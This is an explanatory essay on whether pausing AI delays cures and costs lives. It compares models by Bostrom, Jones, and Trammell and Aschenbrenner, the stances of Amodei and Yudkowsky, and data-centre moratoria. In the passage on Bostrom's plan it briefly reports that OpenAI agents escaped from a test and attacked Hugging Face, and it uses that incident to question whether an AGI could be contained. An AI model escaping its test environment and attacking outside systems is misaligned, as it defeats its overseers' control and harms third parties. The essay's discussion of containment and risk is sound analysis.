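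Even if cures take ten years to reach patients after the AI is built, a one-year pause in AI development still delays them by a year, and about a year's worth of patients miss out. The delay is shorter, and fewer patients miss out, only if other work can continue during the pause. For example, if clinical trials and factories are the bottleneck, and people keep running trials and building factories, a year without AI progress might delay the cures by only a few months.

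Whether AI ends ageing matters more, because most people who die in a given year are old. If AI cured their illnesses but they went on ageing, they might gain ten years each, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. Counting years of life instead of lives therefore cuts the break-even figure to a quarter. Someone who expects AI to end ageing would raise it again, since an 80-year-old would then have as much to lose as a child.

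Nobody knows how much risk a year of research would remove, and this is the hardest number in the comparison to find. If the total risk is only 0.5%, a one-year delay can't remove the 0.75 percentage points needed, but if the total risk is 50%, removing less than a fiftieth of it would be enough. So most of the disagreement about whether delay kills people comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is and how quickly researchers can make it safer.

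### If future generations count

Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives the opposite advice, though it begins with what looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second's delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives.

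He then pointed out that galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny share of the time that extinction would waste. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By the same arithmetic, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one in a billion.

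This conclusion assumes that it's good to create extra happy people and that their welfare matters as much in a million years as it does today. Many people reject the first assumption. Even those who accept it would probably hesitate to let every generation for 10 million years die of curable diseases in exchange for one percentage point. On a middle view, future people count but don't outweigh everything else. The table's figure for the next 10 billion people roughly illustrates this view.

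Delay also has risks, since a war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation while it waits for a safer AI. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed those dangers against the danger from AI and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent from AI. Selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, which is worrying if they make the decision.

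Bostrom had already said in 2003 that the answer changes for someone who cares mainly about people who exist now or will exist anyway. Such a person has to balance those people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe, and so should put more weight on speed. His 2026 paper develops this view in detail, so it isn't a complete reversal.

### Bostrom's case for going sooner

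Some critics of AI development compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to heart surgery. The patient might die on the operating table, but he will die without the operation, and if it succeeds he gains many years. In reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says one could equally claim that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

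His first model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a successful AI would hold everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

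This is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life instead of 1,360, the limit would fall to 33%.

However, hardly anyone in the debate wants to choose between building superintelligence now and never building it. Even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want it eventually. Bostrom therefore uses his second model to calculate how long to wait if safety research cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Some of the results are below.

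| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 15.9 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.9 years |

Waits are short when research is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Waits are longest when the risk is very high and research is slow but still useful.

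One of his simplifications makes short delays look too costly. To get an average of 40 more years, Bostrom assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which is more than three times the real death rate. In reality deaths are concentrated among the old, and most people would survive a wait of a few years. His formula for the best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

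where *r* is the rate at which the risk falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after AI. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, this gives eight months. If we replace his 2.5% with the actual 0.75%, it gives about 11 years. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they get older, but even at 1% a year the best wait would be between eight and nine years. The case for hurrying is therefore a good deal weaker than the table suggests, though an 80-year-old faces a much higher risk of dying than 2.5% a year and would still want to go sooner.

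Other assumptions change the answer just as much. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the advice for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. If life after AI would also be twice as good as life today, the advice is again to launch at once.

A more elaborate version separates the time before developers can build AGI from the time after. Bostrom expects safety research to go much faster once there is a finished system to study, so his proposal, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly towards AGI and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

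That plan needs developers to keep a finished AGI under control while they test it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test, and they were much weaker than the system Bostrom has in mind. If developers can't contain an AGI, a pause that starts after they have built it comes too late.

Bostrom doesn't claim that his models settle what governments should do. A badly designed pause could push the work into military projects or less careful countries, or become permanent. He also deliberately leaves future generations out of the calculation. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says in its working paper version that it becomes "clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. The forum post version says "plausible" instead, which fits the models better.

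### Is extinction the same as everyone's death added up?

In the models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. Each person faces the same risk of death in both cases, but most people think extinction is worse. The equivalence also implies that if a 97% risk of extinction were acceptable in exchange for 1,400-year lives, it would be just as acceptable to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live that long, which almost everyone would call monstrous.

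People also want things that a count of their own remaining years leaves out, such as good lives for their children and a world that carries on after them. One reply to this objection, in the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is that concern for existing people may be only one part of a fuller ethical view, but it's still useful to work out what that part implies. That's a reasonable defence of the research, but it means the 97% doesn't show how much risk society ought to accept.

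The surgery comparison has a similar gap. A heart patient decides for himself, and his death in surgery doesn't kill anyone else. The old and the ill have the most to gain from an early launch, while healthy young people can wait for better odds. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, writes that the race to superintelligence threatens his chance of reaching 65. He calls the accelerationism he sees in Bostrom's paper, and in an essay by the head of Anthropic, "abhorrent".

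### How much is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept for the sake of economic growth. He imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs, but also has a small chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. If the yearly risk is 1%, running the AI for another year brings a gain of 10% of consumption and an expected loss of 1% × 6, or 6%. At a yearly risk of 2%, the expected loss rises to 12%, so people should switch the AI off at once.

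Jones says he made up the two risks for illustration. If the AI is worth starting, how long to run it depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer, which he measures with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, and the best plan is to run the AI for 40 years. This makes everyone 55 times richer, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, the best plan is to stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%.

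The difference is so large because satisfaction has a ceiling when γ is 2. On Jones's numbers, life at today's average income scores 6 and life with infinite wealth scores only 7, so the gain isn't worth a big risk of losing what we already have.

His second model has a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so the average life lasts 100 years. With AI, either growth rises to 10% or income immediately becomes infinite. AI might also halve the death rate, which would raise the average lifespan to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

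| What AI delivers | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite income | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite income and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

For anyone with γ of 2 or more, longer lives justify far more risk than infinite wealth does. Jones calls this "the surprise" in an article from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. Simple arithmetic explains most of this result. The model discounts the future by 1% a year for impatience and another 1% for the chance of dying, so the years ahead are worth 1/0.02, or 50. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. A 25% chance of losing 67 leaves 50 on average, so longer lives alone justify a risk of about 25%.

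For an AI that adds 20 years of life, a gain similar to the one Jones assumes, Bostrom's limit is 33%. This is close to Jones's 29%, even though their models are quite different. Bostrom's limit of 97% comes from assuming that people would live for 1,400 years.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction from AI, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when risk aversion (γ) is 2, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because every later generation lives longer too. But this assumes that later generations could never get longer lives without AI. If ordinary medicine would double lifespans by 2200, refusing AI would only delay the longer lives until then.

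Jones acknowledges that he left out the possibility of waiting while researchers reduce the risk. He published the final version as *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024). Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses, but reported in August 2025 that an error in his code had made it miss some of the best solutions. After he corrected the error, a pause was the best choice in some cases where it hadn't been before.

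Given these results, the case for haste depends mainly on medicine. If superintelligence would only make people richer, Jones's cautious consumers would accept a risk of a few per cent at most. They would accept a much higher risk for a cure for cancer and ageing, but only if there were no safer way to get it.

### Three answers to the same question

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu want AI sooner. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work throughout the economy. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they question the danger that a pause is meant to avert, but don't count the deaths that a pause would cause. They think the argument that AI would cause human extinction rests on parables instead of evidence, and that developers have made models more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 by releasing them, noticing problems and fixing them.

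If they are right, a long pause would be almost entirely harmful, because the risk would be small to begin with and a pause would interrupt the process that makes AI safer. This is a serious objection to stopping now and doing theory for 20 years. It doesn't apply to a slower schedule, since developers can go on studying and repairing the models they already have. The objection also depends on dangerous faults appearing while people can still fix them.

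Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts more weight on both the cures and the danger. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. According to McCarty's summary in *Levers for Biological Progress*, Amodei imagined AI preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. Even so, Amodei said he talked about risks because they were the only thing standing between humanity and a good future.

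In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still expects that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He feels the urgency personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But by September 2026 he had concluded that preventing AI's risks would take more time than companies were allowing, and he writes that "we must slow the pace" at which they improve their models.

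According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder wants external evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt at a global agreement. He isn't asking for a halt, but he believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

By simple arithmetic, up to 1.5% of people now alive, or about 124 million, would die during a two-year delay. If the risk from AI were 10%, the delay would have to reduce it to about 8.5% to offset those deaths, and Amodei clearly expects it to do better than that. His estimate isn't independent, since he sells the technology and his company, Anthropic, was preparing to offer shares to the public. But he has little commercial reason to exaggerate the benefit of going slower, unless he thinks a slowdown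 would protect Anthropic from its competitors.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. This is a good criticism of the question "what risk would you accept?", because someone asked to accept a 10% risk of extinction can instead ask for the risk to be lowered.

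Yudkowsky and Soares would wait much longer. They don't deny the benefits, but they expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, including the people it could have cured. Bostrom's own model also favours a long wait under their assumptions. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best launch date in the model is 35 years away, and if research makes no progress, it is best never to launch.

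If cleverer humans have to grow up before anyone can make AI safe, their plan would still halt AI development for at least 25 years, and more than 1.5 billion people would die in that time. Yudkowsky and Soares think those people would die sooner on the present course. Someone who puts the risk at 5% would blame the halt for many of those deaths.

### Could narrow AI deliver the cures?

Many people who worry about AI hope to avoid this choice by stopping work on general systems but letting scientists use narrow AI to find new medicines. Bostrom's models partly support this hope. He thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AGI if people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90% without AGI, because most people now alive could then expect to live that long.

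The best-known success of AI in biology is a narrow system, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. Working out one shape in a laboratory could take years, but by 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a drug that fits it, but they still have to find out which protein to target and whether the drug is safe.

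Narrow AI has also helped patients directly. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the company BenevolentAI searched a database of medical knowledge for existing drugs that might help and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis treatment. In a British trial of more than 8,000 hospital patients, 12% of those who received it died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the others. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to help read breast scans found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do.

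New drugs have taken longer. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating a fatal lung disease and to design a molecule, rentosertib, to block that target. In a 2025 trial of 71 patients, the group on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while the placebo group lost 20. The result is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people. By the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from scratch.

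Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed the first stage of human trials, well above the usual rate. About 40% had passed the second stage, which tests whether a drug works. That rate is roughly normal, but it is based on about ten drugs, so it may change. So far, AI seems better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones will work.

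General models now do some of this work too. In February 2025 Google presented an "AI co-scientist" built on its general model Gemini. In two days the system proposed an explanation for how some bacteria share genes. It matched a conclusion that a team at Imperial College London had reached after years of research but not yet published. However, Google had given the system an earlier paper by the same team that contained an important part of the answer, which makes the match less impressive. That year FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory, used general language models to suggest an existing glaucoma drug for another eye disease. People carried out the laboratory experiments, and although the results in cells were promising, the drug would need much more testing before it could become a treatment for that disease.

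The established medical successes therefore come mostly from narrow systems, while general systems have mainly produced ideas. That supports the people who want only narrow AI, but it doesn't show that narrow AI could do everything they hope for. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had collected over five decades. Nobody has a comparable collection of cures for ageing, and a narrow system can't easily learn a task without examples. A general system might work out which experiments to run. In September 2026, Amodei still described the great cures as something AI could achieve in the future, so neither approach has produced them yet.

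Clinical trials would slow both approaches, because a new drug against ageing would need years of testing whether people or an AI invented it. Bostrom uses this to argue that systems just short of AGI wouldn't reduce death rates quickly. But the same delay would apply to drugs from a superintelligence, unless it could predict their effects so well that regulators accepted shorter trials.

Narrow AI isn't automatically safe either. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals reported reversing a drug-design program to look for poisons. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Someone could use such a program to kill people, but it wouldn't resist being switched off, so it doesn't raise the fear that leads people to make an exception for AI.

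If narrow AI could provide even a third of the cures, the number of lives lost to a pause in general AI would fall by about a third, and a one-year delay would break even at 0.5 points instead of 0.75. Laboratories could also keep using existing general models under a ban on training stronger ones.

Whether a halt would spare narrow AI depends on the terms of the halt. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in less than two weeks on hardware with roughly that much computing power, so a similar project could probably go ahead. But Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban research into better AI algorithms. AlphaFold borrowed heavily from methods researchers had developed for language models, so a ban on improving those methods could delay the next system like it.

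## Does faster progress in general bring dangerous AI sooner?

Cheap electricity, quick building permits, better chips and more scientists help hospitals and factories, but they also help companies build frontier AI. People who want faster progress in every other field may therefore be hastening the technology they fear. Yudkowsky had noticed this conflict by 2013, when he argued that slower economic growth would probably improve humanity's chances. He was reluctant to publicise his ideas for making countries richer.

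He thought that safety research depends on insights that build on one another, so ten times as many researchers can't finish it ten times sooner. People who build AI without attending to safety can make better use of extra staff and computing power. He therefore thought growth would speed up dangerous AI more than it would speed up safety research.

The effect of ordinary growth is probably small, though. Suppose AI companies spend a fixed share of the economy on computing, and their computing power doubles every year. If the economy grew one percentage point faster for ten years, it would end up about 10% larger, and the companies would have about 10% more computing power. They would reach any given level of computing power only seven weeks sooner. Doubling the supply of AI chips would bring the same level forward by a year. On these assumptions, someone who fears AI can support new housing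 or faster drug trials without worrying that they will bring dangerous AI much sooner. Supporting progress conflicts with that fear mainly in the case of a few things that AI companies need in huge amounts, above all chips and the electricity to run them.

### Risks that build up and risks taken once

"State risk" comes from staying in a dangerous condition, such as a world in which several governments have nuclear weapons. If the chance of disaster is 0.1% each year, the risk over *t* years is 1 − 0.999ᵗ, which is 9.5% over 100 years and 4.9% over 50. If some future technology would end the danger, developing it in half the time roughly halves the risk.

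"Transition risk" comes from moving to a new technology, such as switching on the first superintelligence. If that step has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the chance is the same in 2035 as in 2055 unless people learn to take the step more safely in between, so faster progress helps only if safety work keeps up.

Superintelligence could destroy humanity, but so could other dangers. Suppose the risk from those other dangers is 0.1% a year and a safe superintelligence would end it. Waiting 20 years then adds about two percentage points of risk, so the wait improves humanity's odds of survival if safety research uses the time to cut the risk from superintelligence from 10% to below about 8%. This test is much easier to meet than the one for people now alive, because it doesn't count deaths from ordinary causes during the wait.

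### Can a richer world afford to be safer?

The most careful argument for faster progress is in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment firm.

In their simplest model, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is, and the total risk is the area under the curve of that chance over time. Faster progress means less time at each level of technology, so the area shrinks. If the yearly chance never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen eventually at any speed, so going faster doesn't make it more likely. Stopping for good is the worst choice, since even a 0.1% yearly chance adds up to 63% over a thousand years.

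This gives no reason to expect the yearly chance to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's fuller model supplies one, which is that people buy more safety as they get richer. Technology, *A*, sets the most that people could consume. A planner lets them consume a fraction *x* of it and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The yearly chance of catastrophe is

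δ = δ̄ *A*^α *x*^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, α is positive, and β is larger than both α and 1. New technology raises the danger if *x* stays the same, but a society that puts all its extra wealth into safety can lower it.

When a society is poor, people badly need extra consumption, so the planner accepts the risk that comes with it. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up more of it for safety. The risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that economists have proposed for pollution. The risk falls fast enough to make long-term survival possible only if γ, which Charles Jones also uses to measure how quickly extra money loses its value, is greater than 1.

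For illustration, they take γ as 1.5, growth as 2% a year and the present danger as 0.1% a year. The danger then peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The gain is small compared with what AI-concerned people think is at stake. If losing ten years of safety research raised superintelligence risk from 10% to 11%, that increase would cancel the benefit of the leap. Wealth also provides protection slowly. With these numbers, the danger eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. That is too slow for someone who expects superintelligence within 20 years.

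### What would reverse the result

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which danger grows with technology, but safety improves at a pace that growth can't increase. If technology advances slowly enough, the yearly risk falls quickly and humanity may survive, but if it advances too fast, the risk falls so slowly that a catastrophe becomes certain. This is close to Yudkowsky's worry about research that extra money can't speed up.

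Faster progress can also leave transition risk unchanged or increase it. In their model of this risk, the yearly risk is proportional to the pace of progress raised to a power, ζ. When ζ is 1, doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. When ζ is 2, doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk, so the total doubles.

A planner who responds well to danger can tolerate a higher ζ. Once the planner has begun to spend on safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 if β is 2 and γ is 1.5. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula understates the risk of acceleration, because it assumes that one safety effort can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases can do that, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. They don't claim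 to have settled how growth affects transition risk.

The planner is probably the weakest part of the argument. A commenter in a 2019 discussion of an earlier version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that even rich countries may build dangerous weapons for fear of being conquered. AI companies and governments similarly fear falling behind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that slowing technology would lower the total risk only if there were a severe and lasting policy failure, and many people who fear advanced AI think there is one.

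Another forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, raises the possibility that the peak of the curve is very high, as it might be with AGI. If the danger is 0.1% a year now and AGI will bring 20 years at 5% a year, the risk over those 20 years is 64%. Ten more years of preparation would add about one percentage point of risk, but if they cut the later danger to 4% a year, the risk during the peak would fall to 56%. People who expect such a peak might sensibly delay reaching it and then try to get through it quickly.

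*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies both kinds of risk directly to AI. In its model, a pause removes the risk from sudden jumps in ability, while the risk from running existing systems continues but falls as researchers learn more. Without any pacing, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds, which would lower the chance of catastrophe to about 39% if all the danger still lay ahead. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, and the pause would be less useful if safety research were much slower.

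The latest version of the growth paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), reaches a stronger conclusion than the 2024 version. It says that the growth rate that minimises existential risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Some enthusiasts have taken the work as an argument against restraining AI. *AI acceleration*, a post about the 2024 version in the newsletter Faster, Please!, concludes that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all, and 2PM's *On "Existential Risk and Growth"* (2026) tells business executives that they can outrun risk.

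The 2024 paper doesn't support that reading. Its main result is about speeding up all technologies together, and it says that this isn't an argument against regulating dangerous ones. It names Andreessen's manifesto as an example of a view that its results don't support. In the paper's model, growth makes the world safer largely because richer people accept stricter rules. Someone who wants faster growth and strict limits on AI can therefore accept nearly all of the paper.

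### Faster science and engineered viruses

Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, told 80,000 Hours that he was once frustrated that anyone doubted the value of faster science. He then spent about a year checking whether those doubts were justified. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. This is Clancy's preferred estimate, and it counts gains in both health and income.

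He weighs this against the danger that better biology will let more people engineer deadly viruses. He assumes that the yearly risk jumps at some point, and that faster science brings that point closer. If nothing could end civilisation, science would be worth speeding up unless the new dangers killed more than about 0.15% of people a year. That is about 12 million deaths a year at today's population, far more than in the forecasts he uses.

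The answer is less clear if a virus could end civilisation. Clancy relies on a forecasting tournament with 170 participants, half of them specialists and half "superforecasters", people with a good record on short-term questions. The median specialist gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 4%. They disagreed far more about extinction, where Clancy calculates that the specialists' answers imply a yearly risk 140 times higher than the superforecasters' answers do.

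If the specialists are right, and the long-term future is worth more than 100 years of present human welfare, one version of Clancy's model implies that we shouldn't speed up science. If the superforecasters are right, only someone who puts an enormous value on the distant future should hesitate. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. But in the same tournament, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that score in July 2025. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters, though it doesn't show who is right about viruses.

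The order in which technologies arrive could also change Clancy's answer. If science will eventually produce good defences against engineered viruses, faster progress shortens the dangerous period. But if those defences will come from AI, and faster biology wouldn't bring them sooner, then speeding up biology just gives attackers more time before the defences arrive.

Clancy leaves the risk from AI itself out of his model, partly because large companies drive AI progress, while universities still do most basic biology. More public money for science therefore probably does little to hasten frontier AI. It may do more to hasten dangerous biology, so people who worry about all existential risks have reason to care which science they fund.

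### Reactors for data centres

The conflict is sharpest over electricity. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so that its owner could restart it. Google made a similar agreement in October 2025 for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. Google and Amazon have also signed deals with companies that hope to build smaller, newly designed reactors.

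People who support nuclear power but fear AI have reason to be uneasy about reactors built for data centres. They usually defend nuclear power on the grounds that it replaces coal and saves lives, but a reactor that only supplies a new data centre doesn't replace any coal. But a reactor can run for decades, while AI chips are out of date within a few years. If governments later halted frontier AI, the same reactor could supply homes and factories.

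Some people who take AI's dangers seriously want much more electricity for it. Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence could give many people access to weapons of mass destruction, but he also fears that China will build it first. According to Faster, Please!, he wants the United States to rapidly increase electricity production so that companies build their data centres there. In July 2025, Anthropic similarly called for at least 50 gigawatts of capacity for American AI by 2028. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants companies to slow down. These positions are consistent if outside evaluators and common limits control how companies use the electricity. But companies that have paid for 50 gigawatts of data centres will find it harder to leave them idle.

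### Moratoria on data centres

Many local opponents of data centres want fewer built for other reasons, such as electricity bills and water use. A director of the environmental group Food & Water Watch told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most people dismissed the group's October 2025 call for a national moratorium. By March 2026, about a dozen states and dozens of cities and counties were considering pauses. *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an article by campaigners in Common Dreams, reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has since announced a one-year moratorium. The article also calls for a ban on superintelligence.

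*Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift* (Lacalle, 2026) reports that Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, paused grid approvals in August for data centres of 75 megawatts or more and halted environmental permits in September. Lacalle, a fierce opponent of such measures, says the pause put almost 20% of planned American data centres at risk of delay. Gina Hinojosa, who won the election for governor in November, has said she will halt new projects until the state has new safeguards, according to UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers*. The National Memo's *Why A Moratorium On New Data Centers Makes Sense* says she wants projects to benefit local people and does not want to stop them entirely.

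In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes wider AI laws. They presented it as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". The draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) cites the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. In September, Sanders himself suggested a ban on superintelligent AI, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported.

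Few leading Democrats had joined him by then. Axios questioned possible presidential candidates for *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). None supported halting the technology, though hardly any criticised the idea. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but President Trump can veto a moratorium, and he has promised not to "stifle" AI.

### What AI-concerned people make of them

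The best-known proposals for a halt don't begin with construction. Yudkowsky and Soares would restrict chips and research into algorithms, but they want more nuclear power. The 2025 statement that Sanders's draft cites calls for a ban on superintelligence, so someone could sign it and still oppose his bill. *Pausing isn't policy*, in the magazine Asterisk, accepts that Sanders's concern about AI safety is genuine, but its title suggests that a pause is no substitute for a policy.

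On the forums where many AI-concerned people write, opinion is divided on a moratorium on new data centres. Supporters note that data centres are too big to hide, which could help governments check that others are keeping an international agreement. Opponents reply that existing centres would keep running, that companies would learn to do more with the chips they have, and that an American law wouldn't bind China. Some consider a moratorium poor policy but would accept parts of one to gain allies. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* describes the movement as small, which makes allies valuable.

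A moratorium on data centres might still gain some time. A formula in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) implies that halving the computing power used for AI research delays any given milestone by at most the time that computing power takes to double, if it keeps growing at the same rate. Sunnucks, in *Data center diaspora*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that moratoria could delay up to 45% of planned American data centres. If that left developers with half the computing power they would otherwise have had, and the total still doubled every year, each milestone would come up to a year later. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

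But companies can build elsewhere. The day after the November elections, Alphabet announced a $15 billion data centre project in Malaysia. A consultant quoted by Sunnucks expects that centres for training models will move abroad more readily than those that answer American users' requests, which need to be near those users. People who fear frontier AI would prefer the reverse, because they most want governments to supervise training.

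### Limiting chips or limiting power

Measures that sound alike can have quite different effects on AI and on everyone else.

| Measure | Effect on frontier AI | Who else bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI chips or training | Direct | Mostly other users of advanced AI |
| Freeze on new AI data centres | Slows growth, but existing centres keep running | Builders and users of ordinary AI services |
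| Pause on grid connections for large data centres | Slows companies that can't generate their own power | Other large computing users |
| Blocking new power plants | Slows AI only where electricity is scarce | Everyone who buys electricity |

Blocking power plants is the hardest of these to reconcile with techno-optimism. Lacalle argues that electricity supply and politics hold back American AI, while China's main shortage is of advanced chips, so blocking plants might well slow American AI. But it would also raise costs for steelworks, hospitals and people who want to heat their homes with electricity.

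The Texas pause is narrower, but its threshold makes more sense for managing the grid than for AI safety. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 chips, which would have needed only about three megawatts. A company could fit more than 20 such clusters into a data centre just under the Texas limit. Yudkowsky and Soares would start monitoring at eight chips, which draw about 10 kilowatts.

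Limits on chips therefore target AI much more precisely, without ruling out cheap power. But they are harder to impose, because governments would have to find the chips, inspect how companies use them and persuade other countries to do the same. A state governor can't do that, but can refuse to connect a data centre to the grid.

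## Can a political movement ask for speed in most fields and caution in AI?

Some techno-optimists think politics usually favours blunt measures, such as a freeze on data centres, over precise ones. They fear that even carefully worded warnings about superintelligence will end up slowing work on houses, reactors and medicines too, so they attack the warnings.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz set out this theory in *The Dial of Progress* (2023). He worries a great deal about AI and also founded a small group that campaigns against American laws he blames for holding back shipping and housing. The theory is his guess at why Marc Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, both of whom he admires, had answered warnings about AI with arguments that seemed to him far below their usual standard.

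### A single dial

Suppose a society has one dial that controls how freely people may build and invent. Turning it up brings more houses, cures and cheap power, but also more accidents and lost jobs. Turning it down prevents some of the accidents, but the economy stagnates. The best policy would be to keep the dial high and make a narrow exception for AI. But if politicians and voters can't treat AI as an exception, anyone who asks them to will turn the whole dial down. The resulting AI rules will also protect established companies and restrict useful everyday AI without stopping the dangerous kind.

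Someone who believes this will praise progress loudly in public and raise any worries about AI privately with officials and researchers. They will judge a public argument by whether it moves people toward speed or caution, and won't care much whether it is sound.

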